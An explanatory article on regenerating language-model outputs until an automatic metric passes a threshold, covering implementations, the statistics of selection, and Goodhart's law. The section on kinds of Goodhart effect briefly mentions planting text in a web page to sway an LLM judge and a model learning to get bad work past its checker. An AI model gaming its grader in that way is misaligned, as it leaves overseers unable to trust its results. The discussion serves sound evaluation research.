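# Regenerating language-model outputs until an automatic score is high enough, and the risk of optimising for the score

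## What is metric-guided regeneration, and how does the loop work?

In metric-guided regeneration, software scores each language-model output with an automatic metric and requests another when the score falls below a set minimum. Developers use this loop for support chatbots, document drafting, translation and programming, where a single attempt is often good but not reliably so, and nobody has time to read every attempt. The metric stands in for true quality, what users care about. Researchers estimate true quality with careful human judgment or a much stricter test than the one in the loop.

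Suppose a bank's support assistant answers questions from a page of fees, which lists a charge of 23.99% for late payment of a credit card bill. A customer asks about the transaction charge on a credit card, and the model answers 23.99%, which is the late payment charge. *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, AWS's guide to a checking service in its cloud, gives this exchange as an example of an answer that is relevant but ungrounded, meaning that the source document does not support it. If the developer has set the minimum grounding score at 0.7 and the answer scores 0.4, AWS's service on its own would replace the answer with a standard message. A regeneration loop instead puts the question to the model again, and this time the model may reply that the page lists no transaction charge for credit cards. If that reply scores 0.9, it passes the check and is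 the only one the customer sees.

The delivery company DoorDash has built a similar loop into its support chatbot for couriers. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*, describe how the chatbot finds help articles relevant to a courier's problem, writes an answer from them and checks the answer before showing it. If the answer fails, the system can regenerate and recheck it, or transfer the courier to a human agent. The engineers report that the checks cut hallucinations (statements with no basis in the source) by 90%. That figure covers the whole checking system, not just the retries, and they do not explain how they counted hallucinations.

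### Why a second attempt differs from the first

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. An early draw changes the probabilities for all later tokens, so two runs on the same question can first differ at a single word and end with different claims.

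A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If p_i is the model's probability for token i at temperature 1, the probability at temperature T is

```
p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)
```

If a model gives three possible continuations probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely continuation is always chosen, so regenerating at a very low temperature mostly wastes money. Caching causes the same problem, since many systems save a model's reply and return it when an identical request arrives. DSPy, an open-source framework for building programs out of model calls, addresses both problems. Its resampling tools force the temperature to 1.0 and give each attempt a new identifier so that the cache does not return the old text, according to *Built-in module variants* in its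 manual.

This variation is a nuisance for people who test chatbots. In *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, a later account from DoorDash, Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026) complain that they can no longer trace what a changed instruction will do, as they could with their earlier hand-built decision trees. A regeneration loop uses the same unpredictability. If some of the model's possible answers are good, generating another answer gives another chance of getting a good one.

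### The steps, and what happens when they run out

The loop generates an output, scores it and compares the score with the threshold, the lowest score it accepts. If the score reaches the threshold, the loop returns the output immediately. Otherwise it generates another, up to the retry cap, the maximum number of attempts the developer allows. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the loop needs a fallback.

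```
best = none
feedback = none

for attempt in 1 .. retry_cap:
    output = generate(request, feedback)
    score  = metric(request, output)

    if score >= threshold:
        return output

    if best is none or score > best.score:
        best = (output, score)

    feedback = critique(output, score)   # only if the loop revises

return fallback(best)   # best attempt, refusal or human review
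```

The time and computation needed depend mainly on the pass rate, the chance that one fresh attempt reaches the threshold. Most requests need only one generation and one scoring when the pass rate is high, but users wait through several rounds when it is low. Jia and colleagues call this delay a notable drawback. They conclude that because problem answers are fairly rare, sending those cases straight to human agents can work well.

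Implementations differ a good deal in what they do when no attempt reaches the threshold. DSPy's *Output Refinement* describes tools that return the highest-scoring attempt in that case. This is a sensible default for a summary that is slightly too long, but a poor one for a medical or legal answer, where refusing to answer or having a person read the output would be safer than returning a failed attempt.

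### Choices in the design

A new attempt can start from scratch or build on the failed one. DSPy has a tool for each approach. BestOfN runs the request again, while Refine has a model write advice about what went wrong and adds it to the next request. That model receives the scoring function's source code along with the failed attempt, so it can tailor its advice to raising the score. Testing is needed to tell whether such feedback improves the text or only the score, and the results may differ between the two tools.

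Developers also choose how many metrics to apply and how to combine them. AWS's check computes one score for grounding and another for relevance to the question, and an answer must reach the minimum on both. DoorDash arranged its checks in sequence to save money. A cheap comparison first measures how closely the answer resembles passages of the help articles, and only answers that it flags go to a language model for closer examination. However, an answer that resembles the article but gets one detail wrong, such as the bank's 23.99%, may never reach the language model.

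The developer usually sets the threshold. AWS allows any value from 0 to 0.99, but not 1, which would block everything. For conversational uses of its newer checking tier, it suggests starting at 0.7. What that number means depends on the metric. AWS warns that its two tiers can score the same answer differently and advises developers to test their thresholds on their own data before switching. In other products, the user sets the threshold. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* gives the example of one short command that tells the coding agent Claude Code to bring a web page's score on Lighthouse, an automatic auditing tool, to 90 or above and to stop after five tries.

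### The loop as a software component

Spring AI is the language-model library for Spring, a widely used Java framework for business software. Spring's *Recursive Advisors* documents a feature for repeating a model call until some condition holds. An advisor is code that wraps each call to the model, and a recursive advisor can make the call several times. The library includes two recursive advisors. One repeats the call until the model requests no more tools. The other retries, by default up to three attempts, when an output does not fit a required data format. The library has no built-in advisor that loops on a quality score, but Tzolov (2025), in *LLM Response Evaluation with Spring AI*, supplied complete code for one. Spring's documentation now includes that code, in *LLM Response Evaluation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, for developers to copy.

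Tzolov's advisor asks a separate language model to rate each answer from 1 ("terrible") to 4 ("excellent"). The demonstration sets the threshold at 4 and allows 15 repeats, for a total of 16 attempts. After a failed attempt, the advisor adds the judge's comments and the words "Please repeat until evaluation passes!" to the user's question, but does not include the rejected answer. If attempt 16 also fails, the advisor logs a warning and returns that answer, even if an earlier one scored higher. The response sent to the program that made the request does not indicate the failure.

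The demonstration asks for the current weather in Paris. To give the judge something to reject, Tzolov attached a fake weather tool that picks a temperature at random from −125, 15 and −255 degrees Celsius. In the printed run, the first answer gives −255, the judge rejects it as physically impossible, and the advisor tries again. The second answer gives 15 degrees and passes, and the judge's comment describes the weather data as realistic. The loop worked as designed, but the answer is still useless as a report on Paris because 15 came from the same random draw as −255. The judge received only the question and the answer, so it could check whether the temperature was plausible but not whether it was true.

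Baeldung, a tutorial site for Java programmers, has a smaller version of the same loop and names customer support bots as one of the places where it is most valuable. Its judge scores answers from 0 to 1, and the rubric defines 0.7 as mostly correct but lacking detail or clarity. The code's default threshold is 0.7, and the sample configuration raises it to 0.75. If the judge keeps to the values in the rubric, this small increase makes every "mostly correct" answer fail instead of pass.

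Anthropic sells a version of this loop as a product feature. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a developer writes a rubric, and a grader checks the agent's work against it. The grader uses a separate context so that the agent's reasoning does not influence the verdict. The agent revises until the grader finds that the work meets the rubric or the iterations run out.

| Implementation | Metric | Threshold | Limit | When nothing passes |
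|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, example advisor | LLM judge, 1 to 4 | 4 | 16 attempts | Returns the last attempt and logs a warning |
| Baeldung, tutorial | LLM judge, 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 3 attempts | Returns the third attempt without scoring it |
| DSPy, BestOfN and Refine | Any scoring function | Set by the developer | Set by the developer; 3 in most examples | Returns the highest-scoring attempt |
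| Anthropic, outcomes | Grader with a written rubric | Rubric satisfied | 3 iterations by default, 20 at most | Stops and reports that it reached the limit |
| AWS, grounding check | Grounding and relevance scores | Set by the developer | No retry | Shows a standard message |

### What each kind of metric can detect

Word-overlap metrics are the oldest kind and take the least computation. ROUGE, designed for summaries, counts the words or phrases that an output shares with a reference text written by a person. chrF does much the same with short runs of characters, so it gives partial credit for the right word with a different ending. Suppose the reference is "The monthly fee for maintaining a checking account is 10 dollars." An output that only changes 10 to 100 still contains ten of the reference's eleven words, a recall of 0.91. The correct paraphrase "Keeping a checking account costs you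 ten dollars each month" shares four, a recall of 0.36. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a wrong answer about Apollo 11 would outscore a right one. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined ROUGE as a test of whether answers to questions were correct, and found that wrong answers passed and right answers failed in every setting. Metrics that compare meanings through a neural network handle paraphrase better, but according to the review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) they do not measure factual correctness either.

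Some evidence supports simple overlap scores. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, they correlated above 0.85 with human judgments of correctness on text questions, probably because many of the answers were names. But that correlation was measured across whole systems, where errors on single answers average out, whereas a regeneration loop accepts or rejects one answer at a time. On single answers, LLM judges did consistently better than the other metrics, and even their correlations were only about 0.6 to 0.8. A live loop also rarely has a reference answer to measure overlap against, since nobody has yet written the right reply to, for example, a new customer question. It must compare the output with the source document instead, which favours copying.

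Trained metrics learn to predict the ratings people would give. The best-known families in translation are COMET and MetricX. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes a version from Google Translate that scores a translation using the source text, a reference translation or both. Its developers trained it first on overall ratings, then on a mixture that included scores based on individual errors marked by raters. Such a model can recognise a good paraphrase, which ROUGE cannot. Its accuracy depends on its training examples, so the MetricX team had to add artificial ones for faults that were too rare in the human-rated data, such as omitted content, missing punctuation and fluent text unrelated to the source. Scoring a translation from the source text alone is called quality estimation, and it suits a regeneration loop because a new text has no reference translation.

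A reward model is also a trained metric, but its developers fit it to preferences. People compare two outputs for the same request and choose one, and the model learns to give the chosen output the higher score. The score can reflect qualities that are hard to write into a rule, such as tone, helpfulness or a sensible order of points. But whatever influenced people's choices will also influence the score, and if they could not spot a false statement, the model could not learn from their choices to penalise it.

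LLM judges, language models that a developer prompts to grade or compare outputs, are the most flexible metrics because the developer can change the criterion just by changing the instructions. Tzolov argues that judging is easier than writing, and cites up to 85% agreement between LLM judges and humans, compared with 81% between one human and another. Warne and colleagues make a narrower and more convincing argument. Running a whole support conversation is hard, but answering a single yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the chatbot followed a given policy, is much easier. They trust the judge only after comparing its verdicts with human labels and rewriting its instructions until it makes few enough errors. Deciding whether an answer is "excellent" is a much broader question. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested error detection directly by inserting more and more factual mistakes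 into answers and checking whether the scores fell to match. Plain LLM judges did this much less reliably than methods that calculate factual correctness through explicit steps.

A judge is also limited by the material it can access. According to Anthropic's documentation, the evaluator in Claude Code reads the conversation so far but runs no commands and opens no files, so it can confirm that the tests passed only if the working agent has run them and the result appears in the transcript. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, built a grader for cited research briefs that can verify much more, because it fetches every web address in the brief and checks every quotation against the page.

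Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. They measure what the code does, not how it reads. They give exact results for the cases they cover but don't check any others. If a programmer tests an absolute-value function only on 3 and 0, a function that returns its input unchanged will pass, even though it gives the wrong answer for −3. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, therefore class unit tests with LLM judges as imperfect checks. They contrast both with proof checkers, which accept a mathematical proof only if it is valid. An imperfect check can produce a false pass, which means that the metric accepts a bad output and the search ends. Wrongly rejecting a good output does less harm, as Stroebl and colleagues point out, because the loop can try again.

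### How the loop differs from best-of-n, reranking and training

Best-of-n also scores several outputs from a model, but it has no threshold. It generates a fixed number n and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose three attempts would score 0.62, 0.71 and 0.90, in that order. A loop with a threshold of 0.7 stops at the second and never generates the third. Best-of-3 generates all three and returns the one that scored 0.90. If the scores had been 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, best-of-3 would have returned the output that scored 0.4, while the loop would have gone to its fallback.

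The developer sets how strongly best-of-n selects by choosing n, and how strongly the loop selects by choosing the threshold, with the retry cap as a limit. Stroebl and colleagues make the same distinction between ranking, which picks the best of several candidates, and verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own, though they note that the boundary can be unclear in practice. DSPy's BestOfN combines the two. It stops at the first attempt that reaches the threshold, and picks the best of its n attempts only if none does. Reranking is best-of-n applied to candidates that another process has already produced, such as the leading candidates from a translation system's search. All of these methods favour outputs that the metric rates highly, so experiments on best-of-n and reranking, which are more common, are also relevant to regeneration loops.

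When developers train on the metric, they use the scores to change the model itself, usually through reinforcement learning, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely on every later request. Hugging Face's *Best of N sampling*, from the manual of a popular training library, presents best-of-n as a way to get better output without this training. Regeneration also leaves the model unchanged, so the outputs are the same as before once the loop is off. The loop can only find what the model was already able to write, unless feedback in the request leads the model to write something new.

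Selection also happens during development, but more slowly. Warne and colleagues run simulated conversations, measure the share that an LLM judge passes, change the chatbot's instructions, and repeat until the share is high enough. They are using the metric to choose among versions of a program rather than among answers. DSPy's manual similarly describes using a score at run time to choose which sample to keep and during development to choose which program to keep. A team that uses the same judge for both is selecting on that judge's scores twice.

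### Goodhart's law

The risk of optimising for the score is usually called Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist who was Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, stated the law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun targeting the money supply to control inflation. Goodhart recounts in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted first-person account, that each country tended to choose the measure of money that had until then shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart remarked that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986), a paper from the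 Reserve Bank of Australia, recorded that Australia and Canada had suspended their targets and that Britain and the United States had played theirs down.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997, when writing about audits of British universities. It is a catchier and stronger claim than Goodhart's 1975 original, which he calls a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

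McIntyre (2000) attributes Goodhart's law in finance to the ease with which financial institutions can respond to a target by devising new types of assets, so that money moves out of whatever the central bank is counting. A model that is sampled afresh on each attempt, without feedback, can't respond to the score because it never receives it. The link between score and quality can still fail, because the loop selects outputs by score, and those it keeps include some that the metric overrates. A similar selection effect may have operated in the 1970s, since a central bank that picks the steadiest of several measures from past data will tend to pick one that was steady partly by luck. Loops that pass a critique back to the model are closer to the financial case, because the next attempt can adapt to the judge's comments.

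In either case, the law applies only if there is a gap between the measure and the thing it stands for, and that gap can be very wide in ordinary code. DSPy's introductory example asks for the capital of Belgium and gives full marks to any one-word answer, so "Antwerp" would pass as well as "Brussels". Another example scores a summary only on how close it is to 75 words, with a threshold of 0.9. By its formula, anything from 63 to 87 words passes, whether or not it makes sense. These functions do little harm as long as the model already tends to name the right city and write sensible summaries, because then the metric only has to check length. They do more harm when the model makes errors that the metric cannot detect, and how much depends on how common those errors are among the outputs that pass.

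## What does a threshold do to the outputs that pass?

A loop without feedback only filters what the model already writes, so we can easily calculate which outputs users will see, how many attempts the loop needs and how much true quality improves.

### Which outputs survive

Suppose the model writes output y with probability p(y), and one fresh attempt passes with probability q, the pass rate. The loop returns y on attempt k if the previous k − 1 attempts all fail and attempt k produces y. Adding up the chances for every possible k gives

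```
P(loop returns y) = p(y) × [1 + (1−q) + (1−q)² + ...] = p(y) / q    if y passes
                  = 0                                               if y fails
```

The outputs that pass follow the model's own distribution conditioned on passing. Each becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/q. Suppose that in the bank example the model quotes the late payment charge in 50 attempts out of 100, correctly replies that the page lists no transaction charge in 30, and wrongly promises that transactions are free in 20. If the metric rejects only the late payment charge, the pass rate q is 0.5 and the other two answers double in frequency. Customers get the correct reply 60% of the time and the false promise 40%. With a threshold of 0.7, these percentages are the same even if the correct reply scores 0.95 and the false promise 0.71, because both pass.

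*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that retrying until an output passes gives the closest distribution to the model's own of all those containing only passing outputs. Other ways of enforcing a rule, such as blocking forbidden tokens while the model is writing, distort the output more. If a certain opening nearly always leads to a banned word, retrying makes that opening rare, but blocking the word leaves the opening as common as before and forces the model into an unusual continuation. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) confirms that retrying preserves the model's distribution and blocking does not. Kim and colleagues also point out that ordinary fine-tuning can't guarantee the rule, because it never reduces any token's probability to exactly zero.

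The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the metric always gives the same output the same verdict. An LLM judge may not. If the judge passes output y only some of the time, y's probability is multiplied by its own chance of passing divided by q. A bad answer that the judge passes one time in five can therefore get through, and more retries give it more chances.

A retry cap changes how often a request gets a passing output, but not the mix of good and bad outputs among those that pass. If each attempt passes with probability q, the chance that at least one of K attempts passes is 1 − (1 − q)^K. With a pass rate of 10% and a cap of three attempts, 27% of requests get an answer.

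### How many attempts, and how far the outputs move

If every attempt passes with probability q, the loop needs 1/q attempts on average: two at a pass rate of 50%, ten at 10% and a hundred at 1%. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) gives the same relation for running time. However, using a pass rate averaged over many prompts can badly underestimate the number of attempts. If half the prompts pass 90% of the time and half pass 10%, the average pass rate is 50%, which would mean two attempts per prompt. The true average is 5.6, because the difficult half needs ten each.

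KL divergence measures, in nats, how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs from the model's own. It is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each returned output has become, averaged over the outputs that the loop returns. With a pass rate of q, every returned output becomes 1/q times as likely, so the KL divergence is ln(1/q). OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the same result. The divergence is 0.69 nats at a pass rate of 50%, 2.30 at 10% and 4.61 at 1%.

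*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) proves that regenerating outputs until they pass a threshold cannot raise the model's loss per token, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by more than ln(1/q) divided by the number of tokens, where q is the fraction of outputs that pass. For a 100-token answer and a 10% pass rate, the increase is at most 0.023 nats per token, which is a small amount. Accepted answers will therefore tend to read much like the model's ordinary writing, even if the filter has changed which facts they state.

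For best-of-n, imagine ranking all the model's possible outputs by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single attempt is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n attempts lands at rank u with density n·u^(n−1), so the KL divergence is

```
KL(best-of-n) = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) × ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n−1)/n
```

The formula appears in a footnote of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and many later papers use it. It holds for continuous scores without ties. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove that in general it is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.62 at n = 100 and keeps growing.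 The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same output twice in n attempts, which is usual for long answers but not for one-word ones. Ties in the score also lower the true divergence, so the formula overstates the effect of selecting with a judge that has only four grades.

A loop with a 10% pass rate uses ten attempts on average, the same number as best-of-10, but it moves the outputs further from the model's original distribution, with a KL divergence of 2.30 nats rather than 1.40. The loop continues until it gets an output from the top tenth. Best-of-10 stops after ten attempts, and 35% of the time none of them is that good. A retry cap limits the loop in a similar way if the loop always returns one of its attempts. With a cap of 16 attempts, no output can become more than 16 times as likely as it was originally, so the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 16, about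 2.8 nats.

KL divergence measures how much the outputs change, not whether they improve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) advises against using it to compare optimisation methods, because changes unrelated to quality can increase it. Working out the effect on quality requires an assumption about how the automatic score's errors behave.

### When the metric is a noisy measurement

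The simplest assumption is that scores and true quality both follow bell curves and that the score equals true quality plus unrelated noise. In this example, both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and their correlation is 0.5. If the threshold passes the top 10% of outputs, their mean score is about 1.75 standard deviations above average. Their mean true quality is half as far above average, about 0.88, because the correlation is 0.5. If the threshold passes only the top 1%, the mean score is about 2.67 above average and mean true quality about 1.33.

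| Selection | Average attempts | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in mean score | Rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, 50% pass | 2 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Best-of-2 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Threshold, 10% pass | 10 | 2.30 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| Threshold, 1% pass | 100 | 4.61 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

Raw scores make the distortion look worse. Suppose a model's outputs have an average true quality of 60 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5. The metric is also right on average, but its noise gives the scores a standard deviation of 10, which again makes the correlation 0.5. Gao and colleagues give the formula for this case:

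```
expected quality = average quality
                 + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))
```

The variance of quality is 25 and that of the noise is 75, so on average only a quarter of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Outputs in the top 10% by score have a mean score of 77.5 and a mean true quality of 64.4. About one in six of them is worse than the model's average output. Tightening the threshold to the top 1% takes ten times as many attempts and raises the mean score to 86.7, but it raises mean true quality only to 66.7.

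This overstatement is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions. Every bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bidder has probably overestimated it, so the winner tends to overpay. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-n. The metric's errors average zero over all outputs but above zero over the selected ones, because an output is more likely to be selected if the metric overestimates it. This happens even if the metric doesn't favour any particular kind of output.

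In the bell-curve case, the curse makes the score a poor measure of the gain, but quality still rises with the threshold as long as score and quality are positively correlated. This result depends on the shape of the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when large errors are common enough, the metric and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores.

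*CUS-QA* found correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 for LLM judges on single answers, higher than the 0.5 used here. At 0.8, a 10% pass rate would raise true quality by 1.40 standard deviations instead of 0.88. But the loop compares attempts at the same prompt, so these formulas need the correlation within a prompt, and published figures often mix prompts together. Mixing can raise the correlation, because part of it can come from telling easy prompts from hard ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found such a difference on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. A correct solution outscored a wrong one 79% of the time with all tasks pooled, but 75% of the time among solutions to the same task.

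### When outputs are simply right or wrong

For code or factual answers, the share of accepted outputs that are correct is often a more useful measure. Suppose a correct output passes the metric with probability 0.9 and an incorrect one with probability 0.1. On an easy prompt, where 30% of the model's attempts are correct, an attempt has a 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 chance of being correct and passing, and a 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 chance of being incorrect and passing. Accepted outputs are therefore correct 0.27/0.34 = 79% of the time. On a hard prompt, where 5% of attempts are correct, the same calculation gives 0.045/0.14 = 32%.

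The loop has helped a great deal on both prompts. On the hard one, it has raised the share of correct outputs from 5% to 32%. But further retries can't raise either figure. Passing this metric multiplies the odds that an output is good by nine, since good outputs pass nine times as often as bad ones, and it does so whether the output came on the first attempt or the fortieth. Iyengar's formula for the chance of ending up with a correct answer after at most N attempts makes the limit explicit:

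```
P(correct answer within N attempts) = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

a = chance that one attempt is good and passes
s = chance that one attempt passes
```

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one output passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and it does not depend on N. To raise that share, a developer needs a better model or a better metric. On the hard prompt, a metric that passed every correct output instead of 90% of them would raise the share only from 32% to 34%. Cutting the false pass rate from 10% to 2% would raise the share to 70%.

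False passes do limited damage when the metric is strict and few attempts are allowed. Iyengar proves that they can reduce the chance of a correct answer by at most the false pass rate times the maximum number of attempts. If the metric passes 1% of bad outputs and at most three attempts are allowed, the chance of a correct answer falls by at most three percentage points.

Real systems receive a mixture of easy and hard prompts, and retries then lower the accuracy of accepted answers, which doesn't happen with either kind of prompt alone. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half hard. With one attempt, 24% of prompts get an answer, and 66% of those answers are correct. With unlimited attempts, every prompt gets an answer, but only 56% of the answers are correct. Accuracy falls because easy prompts tend to pass early, leaving mostly hard ones, and not because the metric becomes less reliable.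 After five rejections, 79% of the remaining prompts are hard, and after ten, 93% are. An answer accepted on the first attempt is correct 66% of the time, compared with 39% for one accepted on the eleventh, so the attempt number is useful evidence about whether an answer is correct, and it is easy to record.

This example adapts a model by Stroebl and colleagues, who use the loss from a false pass to decide when to stop. Here, each correct answer counts as a benefit of 1, each false pass as a loss of c, and no answer as 0. The table gives the result per 100 prompts, without subtracting anything for computation.

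| Attempts allowed | Prompts answered | Answers that are correct | Net benefit, c = 0.25 | Net benefit, c = 1 | Net benefit, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 66% | 13.7 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 54% | 63% | 29.2 | 14.5 | −5.2 |
| 6 | 76% | 61% | 38.6 | 16.3 | −13.3 |
| 10 | 88% | 59% | 42.5 | 15.0 | −21.5 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 56% | 44.7 | 11.6 | −32.7 |

If wrong answers do little harm, as might be the case when a person is brainstorming titles, the loop should keep trying. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, six attempts are best. If it does twice as much harm, the system should not answer these prompts at all. If the only options are one attempt or unlimited attempts, unlimited attempts are better as long as a wrong answer does less than 1.11 times as much harm as a correct one does good (c < 1.11), because the extra correct answers then outweigh the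 extra false passes.

An accepted answer to an easy prompt is nearly four times as likely to be right as wrong, so it is worth having unless a false pass does nearly four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. An accepted answer to a hard prompt is more likely to be wrong, and is worth having only if the harm of a false pass is less than 0.47 times the benefit of a correct answer. A developer who could tell easy prompts from hard ones would set a different cap on attempts for each. Most can't do so in advance, and a single low cap is a crude substitute. When Stroebl and colleagues set the quantities in their model from one language model's results on a coding benchmark, the best cap was three or fewer attempts, even with no penalty for computation.

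Real prompts differ in difficulty as much as the simplified split into easy and hard prompts suggests. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, in 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct solution for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A loop would keep sampling solutions to those 44 until it ran out of attempts or a wrong solution passed the metric.

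### The four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the failures covered by Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects. Its basic model is a threshold loop, in which someone who cannot observe the goal directly picks a minimum value of a metric and accepts only what reaches it.

Regressional effects come from noise. An output with a very high score probably has both good quality and a lucky error, so its quality is lower than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It calls regressional effects the easiest kind to beat, because a person who knows how noisy the metric is can discount the score. The formula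 from Gao and colleagues applies such a discount, turning a score of 77.5 into an expected quality of 64.4, which corrects the estimate but doesn't improve the chosen output.

In an extremal effect, selection reaches outputs for which the metric no longer works as it did on ordinary ones. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. A grounding metric could fail in the same way if moderate scores went to well-supported answers but the highest scores went to passages copied from the source that didn't answer the question. Extremal effects are harder to foresee than noise because tests on typical outputs won't reveal them.

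Manheim and Garrabrant use "causal effects" only for cases where someone acts on the metric or its causes instead of just selecting by it. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so picking the longer of two fresh answers may pick the more informative one, but telling the model to write more can add length without information. Gao and colleagues also include selection on a feature that merely accompanies quality, and expect its result to look much like a regressional effect. On Manheim and Garrabrant's narrower definition, fresh resampling has no causal effects, but a loop that passes a critique to the model can have them.

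An adversarial effect needs another agent with its own goals. In the usual story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. In a regeneration loop, the agent might be someone who plants text in a web page to sway an LLM judge, or a model that has learned to get bad work past its checker. Gao and colleagues did not expect the GPT-3 models in their 2022 experiments to be capable of such strategies, but warned that later systems might be.

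The bell-curve and pass/fail examples contain only the regressional effect. In the pass/fail example, false passes are the noise, and accuracy falls from 66% to 56% because the mix of prompts changes. In both examples, the metric is as reliable under strong selection as under weak selection, which rules out extremal effects, and nothing in the loop responds to the score, which rules out causal and adversarial effects. Under these assumptions, tightening the bell-curve threshold always raises true quality. If an experiment finds that tightening the threshold lowers true quality, either the noise has a different shape or another kind of Goodhart effect may be present, as Gao and colleagues conclude from their own results.

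## Does regenerating below a threshold improve document-based answers and reasoning?

Whether regenerating helps depends largely on the metric. In an early study, a loop that scored answers mainly by their overlap with a source document moved them closer to the document, but not reliably closer to human-written answers. Loops that checked individual claims removed some errors but also flagged many true statements. The clearest gains come from mathematics, where researchers trained the metric to predict whether an answer would be correct.

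### ProMiSe, an early direct test

Ramji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Refinement of Language Models from External Proxy Metrics Feedback*, tested a loop called ProMiSe on questions about documents. They used two models that are now old, FLAN-T5-XXL and Llama-2-13B-Chat, but the study is still useful because it reports measures that the loop did not use.

ProMiSe begins with best-of-n. The model writes several answers, and the software picks the one that scores highest on the most metrics. If that answer reaches the threshold on every metric, the software returns it. Otherwise the model writes three revisions, aiming to make one more specific, one more accurate and one more relevant. The software picks the best revision in the same way and returns it if it reaches every threshold. If it doesn't, the software compares it with the answer it came from. It adds up the weights of the metrics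 on which the revision scores at least as well, and replaces the old answer only if the total is high enough. The next round starts from whichever answer the software kept.

The full version uses four metrics. Three are ROUGE scores, which measure what share of the document's words the answer contains (threshold 0.02), how closely its word sequence follows the document (0.05), and how closely it follows the conversation (0.05). The fourth, WeCheck, is a trained model that estimates whether the document supports the answer (0.5). The 0.02 threshold favours long answers. To contain 2% of the words in a 1,000-word document, an answer needs at least 20 matching words, but the human answers in the two test datasets average only about 16 and 13 words.

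Those datasets are MultiDoc2Dial, with 10,204 test questions from conversations about documents such as government benefit pages, and QuAC, from which the team used 1,000 questions with short answers. The table shows the results with all four metrics, before and after revision.

| Model and dataset | Similarity to the document (BERT K-Precision) | Similarity to the human answer (ROUGE-L) | Share of the human answer's words covered (recall) | Mean length in words (human answer) |
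|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, MultiDoc2Dial | 44.55 → 46.60 | 22.30 → 22.38 | 33.68 → 35.58 | 33.0 → 36.1 (15.6) |
| Llama 2, MultiDoc2Dial | 40.68 → 41.46 | 20.36 → 20.06 | 38.59 → 40.00 | 38.6 → 42.6 (15.6) |
| FLAN-T5, QuAC | 48.44 → 50.91 | 38.20 → 35.85 | 40.78 → 41.21 | 17.8 → 21.5 (12.6) |
| Llama 2, QuAC | 46.59 → 48.05 | 28.85 → 26.76 | 38.54 → 39.64 | 28.7 → 32.6 (12.6) |

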